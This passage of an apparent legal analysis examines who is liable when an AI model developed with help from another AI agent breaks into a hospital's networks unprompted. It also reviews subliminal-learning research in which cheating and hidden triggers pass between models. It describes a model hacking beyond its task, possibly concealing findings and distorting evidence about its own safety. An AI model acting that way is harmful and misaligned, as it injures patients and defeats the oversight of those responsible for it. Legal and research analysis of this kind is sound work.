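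Ramakrishnan also points out that courts have generally refused to apply this form of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous items, such as guns, rather than use them. California poses a further difficulty because its courts use an older list of six factors, including the activity's value to the community. A legislature could bypass these obstacles, and a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous by statute.

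### Both routes in the hospital case

The patients injured in California in July have a good chance of proving foreseeability in negligence. The court would probably find a duty, and the risk standard supports describing the harm as unauthorised intrusion by an agent. Jurors would mainly have to decide whether the developer should have tested for unprompted break-ins or restricted Model 2's access before releasing it. If the log entry of 1 May counts as the developer's knowledge, it could also make the failure to act in May and June harder to defend.

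The Hugging Face incident resembles the February patients' case more closely, because OpenAI was also using its models internally. The developer could point out that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and was testing hacking skills, while Model 2 was doing other work. That difference might persuade jurors that an attack was less likely, but intrusion would still be a known kind of danger.

The hospital can use much the same arguments for damaged equipment, but not for income it lost without any damage to its property. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty that would help the hospital, which is to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He suggests that courts could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to define that duty when an intrusion costs the victim money but causes no tangible damage. The hospital could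 not count on courts making such a substantial change in the law.

A claim based on abnormally dangerous activity would probably fail for the July events, because the developer was supplying Model 2 to a customer. The February patients could answer that objection, because the developer was then using the model itself. They would still have to prove that a highly significant risk remained even with reasonable care, which would be difficult if the developer could have kept Model 2 off outside networks while its staff studied what it could do.

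## Establishing what could have been known when a model did the research

If the hospital case reaches trial, the developer will argue that nobody could have known what Model 2 would do. The patients will look for evidence that the danger was already on record or could have been discovered. They might find a note that Model 1 wrote and no person read, a fact that the developer or a rival kept secret, or a test that would have revealed the danger if anyone had run it. But they might find that only a later, stronger model could have discovered the danger, which would help the developer.

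Courts have dealt with company secrets and neglected tests for decades. They have little experience of research notes that no human wrote or read.

### Findings that a model recorded and nobody read

Under the EU defence, the developer can argue that a log entry is not yet scientific knowledge. Researchers normally check an observation before they rely on it, and models record many observations that turn out to be wrong. Even a flagged entry would probably go unread, because Anthropic's staff read only about 50 of the transcripts flagged each week.

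The patients would answer that knowledge can be accessible even if nobody has looked at it. The Advocate General's Manchurian article was hard to obtain because of its language and limited circulation, but the developer can search Model 1's log on its own servers at any time. Izquierdo Grau argued that AI tools make it harder to plead ignorance of published research, and his point applies at least as well to a company's own files.

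Developers' plans for their logs also help the patients' case. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic says it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. The company calls this goal "eyes on everything". If a leading developer thinks this is feasible, others will struggle to argue that nobody could have searched their logs.

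The patients seem to have the better argument, as long as a search would have picked out the entry as important. If Model 1 raised a thousand false alarms for every true one, the developer would not have learned much from finding the entry. No court has decided whether an unread machine record is accessible knowledge, so this answer is an inference from the general test.

The log is relevant only to the defence, not to whether Model 2 was defective. The Queen's Bench Division quoted Lord Justice Chadwick's remark in the sleeping-bag case that it is irrelevant whether a hazard "has come, or ought reasonably to have come, to the attention of the producer". The patients can therefore prove a defect without proving that anyone at the developer knew of it.

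In a Californian warning claim, *Anderson* covers risks that were known or knowable in light of the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical ...", so the developer could also argue that a private log entry does not meet that description. The patients would reply that a company must also warn of a danger it actually knows about, and the parties would then dispute whether the developer knew what Model 1 had written.

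### Whether a company knows what its models record

A company has no mind, so the law attributes to it what certain people know. Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a company generally has notice of a fact if its agent knows or has reason to know it and the fact is material to the agent's duties. California's Civil Code has a similar rule for information that an agent should pass on. If a human engineer had written the entry of 1 May, the law would probably treat the developer as having known of the danger, even if the engineer's manager never opened the file.

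In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs.

These rules concern people. A comment in the same *Restatement* explains that a computer program cannot legally be an agent and is an instrument of whoever uses it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) likewise starts from the position that AI is property and has no legal duties. The developer could therefore compare the log to a pressure gauge that nobody checked.

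A decision from Singapore gives the developer some support. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price, and the Court of Appeal had to decide what one party knew about the mistake. The majority considered what the programmer had known, not what the program had processed. But that program followed fixed rules, whereas Model 1 can discover things that none of its programmers knew. What they knew is therefore a poor guide to what the developer could have learned from the model.

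The gauge comparison may not help the developer much, because a company that installs a gauge and never checks it may be careless. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* distinguishes between having information from which a reasonable person would infer a fact and being in a position where a careful person would have found it out. The second, "should know", fits an unread log well, and a court can apply it without pretending that Model 1 is an employee.

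Commercial law offers a practical test. Under section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted with some variations, an organisation has notice of information from the time it would have reached the right person with due diligence. Due diligence means maintaining reasonable routines for passing on significant information. Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly held in a 1996 dispute over contaminated land that a company must organise itself so that staff record information likely to matter later and look it up when they have reason to.

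Neither rule was designed for personal injuries, and in 2016 the German court refused to combine different employees' knowledge to prove that a company had caused harm intentionally. Even so, the focus on routines suits AI logs. A developer that missed a credible report of a dangerous ability would have a good answer if its system normally sent such reports to a responsible person, but a poor one if it had no such system.

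One argument for a stricter rule, which would attribute everything a model records to the company, is that a developer could otherwise reduce what it legally knows by replacing engineers with models. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake, treating the computer's error as the company's own. But that case concerned what the company had done, not what it knew. A strict rule would have odd results, because thousands of agents may record contradictory findings. If one agent wrote that Model 2 could break into networks and another wrote that it could not, the developer would legally know both. A test based on reasonable routines avoids this problem.

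If Model 1 had hidden its finding, the developer might also argue that knowledge of the finding should not be attributed to the company. Agency law normally makes an exception for what an agent conceals while acting solely for its own or someone else's purposes. This exception fits Model 1 poorly because the model has no legal interests of its own. Anthropic's policy also warns that models used inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. A developer that has read this warning has a reason to check Model 1's work by other means.

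Actual human knowledge still matters for some remedies. To obtain punitive damages from a company in California, a claimant generally has to show that an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the misconduct or knowingly approved it. A log that nobody read would not be enough to prove either.

### Logs as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use an AI system's observable behaviour as evidence about the people responsible for it. The system's pursuit of goals would be evidence of intent, its predictions would be evidence of foresight, and its safety features would be evidence of care. A court would then map how each person, company and AI system contributed to the harm.

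In their main example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave only a general instruction and can deny having intended the copying. The hospital case raises a similar difficulty, because the developer's staff approved summaries while Model 1 made the detailed choices.

Under this proposal, if Model 1 predicted in a log that its successor would attack networks, that log would support a finding that the developer could have foreseen the attacks. That seems reasonable if the log is only one piece of evidence. A model's prediction does not prove that any person foresaw the danger, and the patients would still have to show that someone should have looked at the prediction.

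California's hearsay rule would probably not exclude the log. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a case about photographs from a red-light camera, the state's Supreme Court reasoned that hearsay is a statement by a person and that a machine cannot make one. The developer could object that a language model's written conclusion is more like an opinion than a photograph, and that nobody can cross-examine Model 1. That objection has some force if the patients use the log to prove that Model 2 had the ability, but much less if they use it to show that the developer had a warning it should have investigated.

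### Secrets of the developer and its rivals

If the developer's staff knew about the danger before release and told nobody, the developer would find it very hard under US law to deny that the harm was foreseeable or that a warning was needed. Under the EU defence, a developer might make the odd argument that its secret knowledge does not count because it was inaccessible to everyone else. The preamble to the 2024 Directive refers to accessible knowledge and "not to the actual knowledge of the manufacturer".

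The argument should fail because those words are meant to stop manufacturers from pleading ignorance, and a defect that the developer's own staff had found was plainly discoverable. The developer would do better to argue that its secret evidence was unclear. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Ambiguous test results may not establish a danger, though they can be a good reason to run more tests.

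If another company had discovered in January 2027 that a common training method produces models that break into networks, and had kept this as a trade secret, the developer of Model 2 would have had no lawful way to obtain the finding. Under the EU test, the finding would have been even less accessible than the Manchurian article, and a US court would probably not hold that a reasonable developer should have known it.

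The patients could still use the discovery as evidence of what was possible. If the rival used ordinary methods and widely available models, the developer could have made the same discovery. If the rival needed its own unreleased model, the evidence would be much weaker.

The patients might have trouble learning about the secret at all. The disclosure rules in the 2024 Directive apply only to the parties to a case, so patients in Munich would need another legal route to a rival's records. Patients in California could subpoena the rival, though a judge would probably limit who could see the documents.

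### Tests that nobody ran

The law is most settled on tests that a manufacturer could have run but didn't. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a US appeals court held that a manufacturer must keep up with new discoveries in its field and test its own product. The English sleeping-bag case showed that the EU defence also fails if a test that required no scientific advance would have revealed the defect.

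In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that the foreseeability of harm from AI depends largely on how carefully the developer has studied its system. People predict each other's behaviour by common sense, but AI systems fail in ways that common sense does not anticipate. Rane proposes that courts presume AI behaviour to be less predictable than human behaviour. Developers could rebut this presumption by publishing full analyses of a model's behaviour, letting independent testers examine realistic uses, and releasing data and code that others can verify.

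The developer would ask which test it should have run, since a general-purpose model can do an almost unlimited number of things. It could cite *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, writing for METR, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. That makes it harder for the patients to argue that Model 1 could easily have designed the missing test.

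However, METR was studying abilities relevant to AI research, not a tendency to attack hospitals. Human experts already knew how to test for hacking. Difficulty in measurement is also a reason to rely less on tests and more on restricting what a model can do. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that harmful data can pass safety screening, which is a reason to rely more on such restrictions and less on checks of training data as well.

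Some dangerous behaviour is discoverable in principle but so rare that a short test would miss it. If Model 2 attacks a network in a proportion p of ordinary tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing at least one attack in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose that the behaviour appears in one task in 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a test of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. At $10 a task, the larger test would cost $300,000. In negligence, the patients would have to show that a reasonable developer would have spent that much. The EU defence depends on whether the knowledge of the time made discovery possible, however expensive, so the cost would probably not excuse the developer.

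Unlike most products, a model can be tested years later in almost the same conditions. If the developer has kept copies of Model 2 and its testing software, an expert in 2029 can run a test that the developer could have run in February 2027 but didn't. Because the expert will know what to look for, a fair test should include only tasks and methods that someone had reason to try at the time.

### Discoveries that needed a stronger model

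Suppose that in 2028 the developer asks a new system, Model 3, to examine Model 2, and Model 3 finds the danger within an hour. The developer has a strong argument that nobody could have found it before the attack. On either reading of the 2024 Directive, the defence should succeed if no model that could find the danger was accessible before the injuries.

In a similar dispute, the hepatitis case before the Queen's Bench Division, the blood services pointed out that a later, safer product does not by itself make an earlier one defective in law. A claimant could answer that the producer might have taken the same steps five years earlier. In the hospital case, the patients could test this by giving Model 1 the same instructions as Model 3 and a similar amount of computing power. If Model 1 also finds the danger, Model 3's greater ability was unnecessary, and the developer failed to run an available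 test.

What could have been known may change within months. Newsroom America reports that in METR's original analysis, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, which is also the time between Model 2's release and the attack. If the developer was already running Model 3 internally in June 2027, the whole-period reading would probably require it to take account of what Model 3 could have found. A rival's unreleased model would not count in the same way, because the developer could not use it.

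In a US warning claim, a danger that only a future model could reveal is unknowable. A California design claim may survive, because *Barker* allows jurors to judge a design's danger with hindsight. If the developer used Model 3's finding to improve Model 2 after the attack, *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) would probably allow the jury to hear about the improvement in the strict liability claim. California does not allow such improvements as proof of negligence. The patients' negligence claim would have to rely on general precautions, such as restricting access to networks.

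### The likely results

The table assumes that Model 2 was defective and caused the injuries, that the knowledge in question existed by the date the rule makes relevant, and that California law governs the US claims.

| Knowledge | EU defence | US product liability | US negligence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 recorded the danger, but nobody read it | Probably fails | Warning claim possible if the developer should have found the entry; design claim does not need it | Good evidence of carelessness if reasonable routines would have caught it | Inference |
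| The developer knew and kept it secret | Fails | Warning claim likely to succeed on knowledge | Foreseeability very hard to deny | Authority in the US; inference in the EU |
| Only a rival knew | Probably succeeds, unless ordinary methods would have led to the same discovery | Warning claim probably fails; design claim may survive | Little help to the patients by itself | Mostly inference |
| An available test would have shown it | Fails | Warning claim can succeed if the patients identify the test | Depends on the cost of the test and the size of the risk | Authority |
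| Only a later model could have found it | Succeeds | Warning claim fails; design claim may survive | Fails unless general precautions were justified anyway | Authority on unknowable risks; inference on when a model becomes available |

### Do public warnings make the danger known?

AI companies have published warnings about automated research for some time. By March 2025, Anthropic had thresholds for AI research abilities, and that month it separated automating entry-level research from dramatically accelerating progress. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, it reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

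It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, two years' progress in one year is equivalent to using 81 times as much.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it disclosed that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. It also warned that it "may lose visibility across certain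 processes" as Claude speeds up its work.

The patients would use these statements to argue that the whole industry knew automated research could produce dangers people might miss. The developer would reply that a general warning does not reveal a particular defect, and that a doubled rate of progress does not show that any model will attack a hospital. The developer could also quote the warning about lost visibility to support its claim that no person could have discovered the danger.

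The reply is good against the EU defence, because a warning about the pace of research does not make a specific defect discoverable. Izquierdo Grau mentions a contrasting case, a 1961 letter to *The Lancet* in which the doctor William McBride reported malformations in babies and suggested thalidomide as the cause. The letter named the product and the injury, so readers knew what to investigate.

The reply is weaker in negligence, where a general warning can be a reason to look for specific dangers. One passage in Anthropic's policy particularly helps the patients because it concerns how people check AI research. It warns that when AI does much of the work behind a risk assessment, models may be able to distort the evidence, so developers should apply very high standards of proof. Staff instead approved Model 1's summaries without examining the underlying work.

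Some public statements are also more specific. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Three months later, the Hugging Face incident showed that models might use such abilities against other companies without being instructed to. Together, these facts make a test for unprompted break-ins an obvious precaution, though neither proves that Model 2 would attempt one.

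If the defendant had published its own safety policy, the patients could compare its conduct with that policy. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the Supreme Court of California allowed jurors to consider an employer's safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though such rules do not conclusively set the standard. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at the automated research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursue the goals in a separate roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as ambitious, not as hard commitments. A developer that misses an ambitious target may still have been careful, but it would have more trouble explaining why it never tried to meet the target.

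### The log entry of 1 May

The entry in the hospital case records that Model 2 could break into networks, but not that it would do so without instructions. The developer would therefore rely on its narrow description of the defect as a tendency to break in without instructions.

That distinction is fair, but after the Hugging Face incident, a careful reader of the entry would still have had good reason to restrict Model 2's network access while staff investigated. The developer could have done that quickly because it ran the model on its own servers.

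On the release-date reading of the EU defence, the patients would ask an expert to repeat Model 1's work with the tools available in February. If the expert finds both the ability and the tendency, the defence fails. On the whole-period reading, the log entry probably defeats the defence if the court accepts that an unread log is accessible and that the entry would have led the developer to the defect. If the court defines the defect as the tendency alone, the patients would need to show that a follow-up test in May or June would have revealed it.

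In California, the patients do not have to prove that the developer knew of the entry on the day Model 1 wrote it. The attack came 61 days after the entry, so even a monthly search of the logs for dangerous abilities would have found it in time. If the monitoring system had flagged the entry but ranked it below the 50 that people read that week, the developer would have to explain why a report of independent hacking ranked so low, and a good explanation might satisfy a jury. If the developer had no routine for finding such reports, the entry would be strong evidence that it was careless in May and June, even if it had taken reasonable care before release.

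## Tracing a defect through successive models

Even if the developer could have known of the danger, the patients must still prove what caused their injuries. A complete account would trace the injuries to Model 2's attack, the attack to the training step that made Model 2 likely to attack, and that step to the person or company responsible.

Some claims don't require a full account of how the defect arose. In a strict product liability claim, the patients have to connect their injuries to Model 2's lack of safety, whichever training step produced it, just as a driver whose brakes fail does not have to find the worker who fitted them. In negligence, the patients can choose which careless act to allege. If they argue that the developer should have restricted Model 2's network access, they must show that the restriction would have stopped the attack, and how Model 2 came to behave that way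 hardly matters.

The training step matters much more if the patients allege careless training, or if another company supplied the earlier model or some of the data.

### Why the training step is hard to find

When people design a model, someone can usually explain a disputed change. If Model 1 developed Model 2, there may be no such person, because Model 1 may have made thousands of small changes to Model 2's data, scoring and code while the developer's staff approved only summaries. In negligence cases, the plaintiff must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's careless act. If forty changes each made Model 2 slightly more aggressive, undoing any one of them might not have prevented the harm. This problem is manageable if one developer is responsible for all forty changes, but serious if they came from several companies.

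A harmless example shows that a developer can sometimes trace a habit through several models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Staff compared outputs from training and found that the reward for sounding nerdy favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The habit had also spread to answers without that personality, and many of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins.

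OpenAI noticed the pattern in November 2025 but did not find the cause until after GPT-5.5 had started training, so the pattern reached another model. OpenAI was searching its own records for the source of an easily counted word, whereas the patients would be searching another company's files for the source of a rare behaviour.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could search its training data for goblins because the word appeared in it. But in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that contains no reference to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes their experimental design and repeats part of it.

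Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it to love owls, and have it write sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a "student" model on the rest. A control student trains on numbers from a model without the trait. If the first student names owls as its favourite animal much more often than the control does, the numbers must have carried the preference.

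In the repeat, each student trained on 10,000 answers. One student, Qwen2.5-7B, named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary numbers and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. A statistical classifier could barely separate ordinary numbers from those of a teacher that favoured pandas, scoring 0.53, against 0.50 for guessing. But another student, Ministral 8B, hardly changed, and Qwen became less likely to name some of the animals its teachers favoured.

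In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour closer to the hospital case. They altered a teacher so that it cheated at a computer chess game, then trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for the others, although their training data contained no names or French.

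In these two experiments, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next number, which contain more information than the numbers alone. The French habit also passed to students trained on the numbers alone, but more weakly and with 50 times as much data.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning that their training started from the same set of weights. Their explanation is that imitating the teacher, even on an unrelated task, moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the changes that gave the teacher its trait. Later results mostly support the importance of a shared base, but it is not strictly necessary:

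- Dubiński and colleagues improved a student's letter counting from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% through unrelated text. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, practically the same as its control.
- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students trained on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The one that shared the teacher's base named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, and the other in a few percent.
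- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer even between models with different architectures. With a shared base, 97% of students came to prefer the teacher's animal more than any control did, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

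Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities, and in that setup sharing a base model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. However, those probabilities covered animal names, so the training signal was more closely related to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model, but Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they adjusted all the weights.

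### From possible inheritance to proof

In toxic chemical cases, US courts distinguish general causation (whether a substance can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused this claimant's disease). The subliminal learning experiments are good evidence of general causation because they show that a model can pass a harmful tendency to its successor through data that looks harmless. A developer therefore cannot rule out inheritance by having someone read the data.

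They do not show that this has happened in any deployed model. Dubiński and colleagues explicitly leave open how much the effect matters in commercial training, which uses larger and more varied data. The patients would have to show that Model 1 tended to break into networks and that Model 2 trained on its output, and their case would be much stronger if the two models were built on the same base model. If Model 1 had no such tendency, Model 2 more likely learned to break into networks from the rewards in its own training.

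The most direct test would be to retrain Model 2 without Model 1's data and see whether the tendency disappears. That could cost as much as the original training, and a smaller copy might never develop the ability to break into networks.

Experts can estimate which training examples influenced a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two methods. One searches the training data for text that matches the model's output. This would find text mentioning goblins but not a tendency hidden in numbers. The other estimates how each example changed the model's weights and predictions. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still calls determining which data most influenced an output "a fundamental open problem".

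Training data attribution methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A judge could reduce that risk by requiring both sides' experts to name their methods before seeing any results.

An expert may still be able to trace a defect after the training data has been deleted. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying inherited traits from the changes in a student model's weights, without the data that caused them. The expert would need access to the weights, which the developer controls.

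### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

If the Munich patients ask for disclosure under Article 9 of the European Union's 2024 Directive, the court can make the developer compile or classify its evidence into new documents, according to the preamble. This would help when the raw material is millions of lines of agents' logs. The court must keep disclosure necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees a document or attends a hearing.

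Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Suppose the developer automatically deletes logs after 30 days. The 1 May entry would be gone by the end of the month, well before the attack. Because the evidence would no longer exist, the court might not presume a defect from the developer's failure to disclose it.

Under Article 10, a court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. An unprompted attack on a hospital looks like an obvious malfunction. The preamble to the European Union directive also mentions products that lack legally required logging functions, but those logs cover how a product operates, not how the manufacturer developed it.

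Once the patients establish a defect, the court presumes that it caused their injuries if injuries of that kind are typical of such a defect. If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, they need only show that a defect, the causal link or both are likely. Under the preamble, machine learning is an example of complex technology, and claimants should not have to explain how an AI system works internally. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

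None of them connects a careless training decision to a model's behaviour. The AI Liability Directive might have filled part of that gap, but the Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). If the February patients have only a fault claim under German law, Article 10 does not help them.

### Does a presumed defect defeat the development-risk defence?

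The developer can accept the court's presumption of a defect and still plead that nobody could have discovered it. It might even argue that if the technology is too complex for the patients to prove the defect after full disclosure, as they claim, it was also too complex for anyone to find the defect before release.

This argument has two weaknesses. The presumption takes account of the difficulties of an injured person with limited money and expertise, whereas the defence depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge. The argument also confuses a defect with its origin. People noticed OpenAI's goblins months before anyone knew where they came from. Similarly, a test might have revealed that Model 2 attacked networks even if nobody could say which training step caused it.

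A presumed defect may make the defence harder to prove. If the court presumes only that Model 2 was unsafe in some respect, the developer has to show that no available test would have revealed a problem that nobody has identified. The developer would probably try to identify the defect and describe it narrowly, but it would need the same training records that the patients want to see.

The patients would be wise to rely on obvious malfunction where they can, because then they do not have to argue that the case is too complex for them to prove.

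### Discovery and lost records in the US

In the United States, parties can use discovery to demand relevant documents, question staff under oath and subpoena companies outside the lawsuit. But US law has no general counterpart to the EU presumption for excessively difficult cases. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that AI's complexity can leave the facts too unclear for a claimant to prove negligence, and that courts developed strict product liability partly to relieve claimants of this kind of burden.

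Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses an electronic record it should have kept for expected litigation, because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot replace it. The court can then take measures to repair the harm to the other side. It can also tell jurors to presume that the record was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to keep it from the other side.

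Automatic deletion after 30 days would erase the log entry before the developer had any reason to expect a lawsuit, so the rule would probably not apply. It could apply if the developer kept deleting relevant logs after the attack on 1 July. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) identifies a similar gap in copyright cases. Sanctions apply to a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, but not to a company that designs its training process to create no lasting evidence.

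Because the burden of proof differs, the missing entry would weaken the developer's defence in Munich but the patients' warning claim in California.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) might help the California patients. A man and his son drowned in a motel pool without a lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The Supreme Court of California made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. But the motel had broken a safety statute, so the patients would have to find a comparable duty to keep development logs.

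### Records that would settle the dispute

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Lineage: base model, sources of data and rewards, and saved copies from each stage of training | When the behaviour first appeared, and whether Model 1 could have passed it on |
| Approvals: what staff saw, what they decided and when | Which person or company was responsible for a change |
| Test results, including failed tests and rejected designs | Whether anyone could have discovered or avoided the danger |
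| Agents' logs: instructions, actions and findings, with dates | What Model 1 did, and who could have read its findings |

Saved copies would be particularly useful for finding the stage at which the tendency appeared. If the tendency persists once it has appeared, an expert can test the middle copy, discard the half of the sequence that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Searching 1,000 copies this way takes about ten rounds, since 2^10 = 1,024. Each round may need thousands of test tasks if the behaviour is rare, but that still takes much less computation than training the model again.

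Other industries already keep such records. Kierans and colleagues describe the aviation standard DO-178C, which requires documentation and traceability throughout the life of aircraft software, and argue that it has not held back innovation. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers can link a line of aircraft code to the requirement it fulfils but cannot do the same for an individual model weight. They can still record which data, rewards and decisions went into each stage of a model's development.

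### If Model 1 came from another company

Suppose another company, the supplier, made Model 1, and the developer paid to use it. Everything else in the hospital case stays the same.

The July patients in Munich can still claim their whole loss from the developer without tracing anything back to Model 1, because the developer is the manufacturer of Model 2. Whether they can also sue the supplier depends on what Model 1 contributed.

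| Model 1's contribution | Supplier's likely position under the 2024 Directive | Proof that Model 1 passed on the tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights were the starting point for Model 2 | Probably the maker of a component | Fairly strong if Model 1 behaves the same way |
| Its outputs were training data for Model 2 | Uncertain, because the data may be only information | Much stronger if the models share a base |
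| It chose Model 2's training methods | Probably the maker of a tool, not a component | Depends on the agents' logs |

A component has to be part of the product or connected to it, so a machine that makes brakes is not a component of the car. In the hospital case, Model 1 mainly designed the training, so it looks more like the brake-making machine than a component. The patients could argue that Model 1 was itself a defective product, but they would have to trace its error through Model 2 to their injuries.

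Even a component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the instructions it received from that product's manufacturer. The supplier would rely on this defence if the developer had set no safety limits when it told Model 1 to maximise programming scores.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a way to connect such models in copyright law. If a court has ruled that training an earlier model infringed copyright, and a later model derives mainly from its weights or outputs, the later model's developer would have to prove that the model has an independent lineage or that the taint was removed. The proposal works less well for dangerous behaviour, because a successor may not inherit it. The experiments support presuming inheritance if both models share a base and behave in the same way, but they offer little support if the earlier model only supplied data to a model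 with a different base.

If the developer and the supplier are both liable, Article 12 lets the patients recover full compensation from either. The one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. Tracing the defect to a training step matters most in this dispute between the companies, which can afford experts and hold most of the records.

The developer might also blame its customer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a developer could argue that a user who bypasses a model's safeguards breaks the chain of causation. Under Article 13, this argument would help the developer in Munich only if the customer's conduct was the sole cause of the harm.

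California divides the loss differently. Suppose that a patient wins a negligence claim for $10 million, made up of $6 million for medical costs and lost earnings and $4 million for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 70% of the fault to the developer, 20% to the supplier and 10% to the customer. Under section 1431.2 of the Civil Code, each is liable for all of the economic loss but only for its own share of the rest. The patient could therefore collect up to

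$6 million + 70% × $4 million = $8.8 million

from the developer, and would need the other two for the remaining $1.2 million. On a strict claim in Munich, the developer would owe the whole of whatever the court awarded.

AB 316 would not prevent this division, because the developer would be blaming the supplier, not Model 1 itself. The supplier would answer that it sold a general research tool and had no say in how closely the developer checked the results.

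If models from two suppliers had written training data and nobody could tell which had passed on the tendency, the patients might rely on *Summers v. Tice* (1948). In that case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that his own shot had not caused the injury. To use this rule, the patients would first have to show that both suppliers had been careless.

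If only the supplier's servers held the log entry, the Munich patients would have to sue the supplier as well to obtain it under Article 9. The developer would also have a better argument that the entry was not accessible knowledge, unless its contract let it download the logs of the agents it was paying for.

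## Comparing how liability rules affect precaution

The rules described so far determine who pays after an accident. They also influence what a developer does beforehand, because its managers can work out which precautions would save the company money. Under some rules, finding unknown dangers saves the developer no money.

### How each rule encourages care

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, looks for the level of care that minimizes the cost of precautions plus the expected harm from accidents. In his example, an accident causes a loss of 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if no care is taken. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and reduces it to 8%. The totals are 15 for no care, 13 for moderate care and 14 for high care, so moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

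Under strict liability, a company pays for its precautions and the accidents, so it chooses moderate care to minimize its total cost. Under negligence, it chooses the same level if the court requires moderate care, because it then spends 3 and owes nothing. The remaining expected loss of 10 falls on the company under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

Customers who know a product is dangerous can also push the company to take care by refusing to buy it. That pressure does little to protect the patients in the hospital case, because they didn't choose Model 2.

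Under strict liability with a development-risk defence, the company pays for harm from defects that someone could have discovered, however careful the company was, and victims bear the harm from defects that no one could have discovered.

### A worked example

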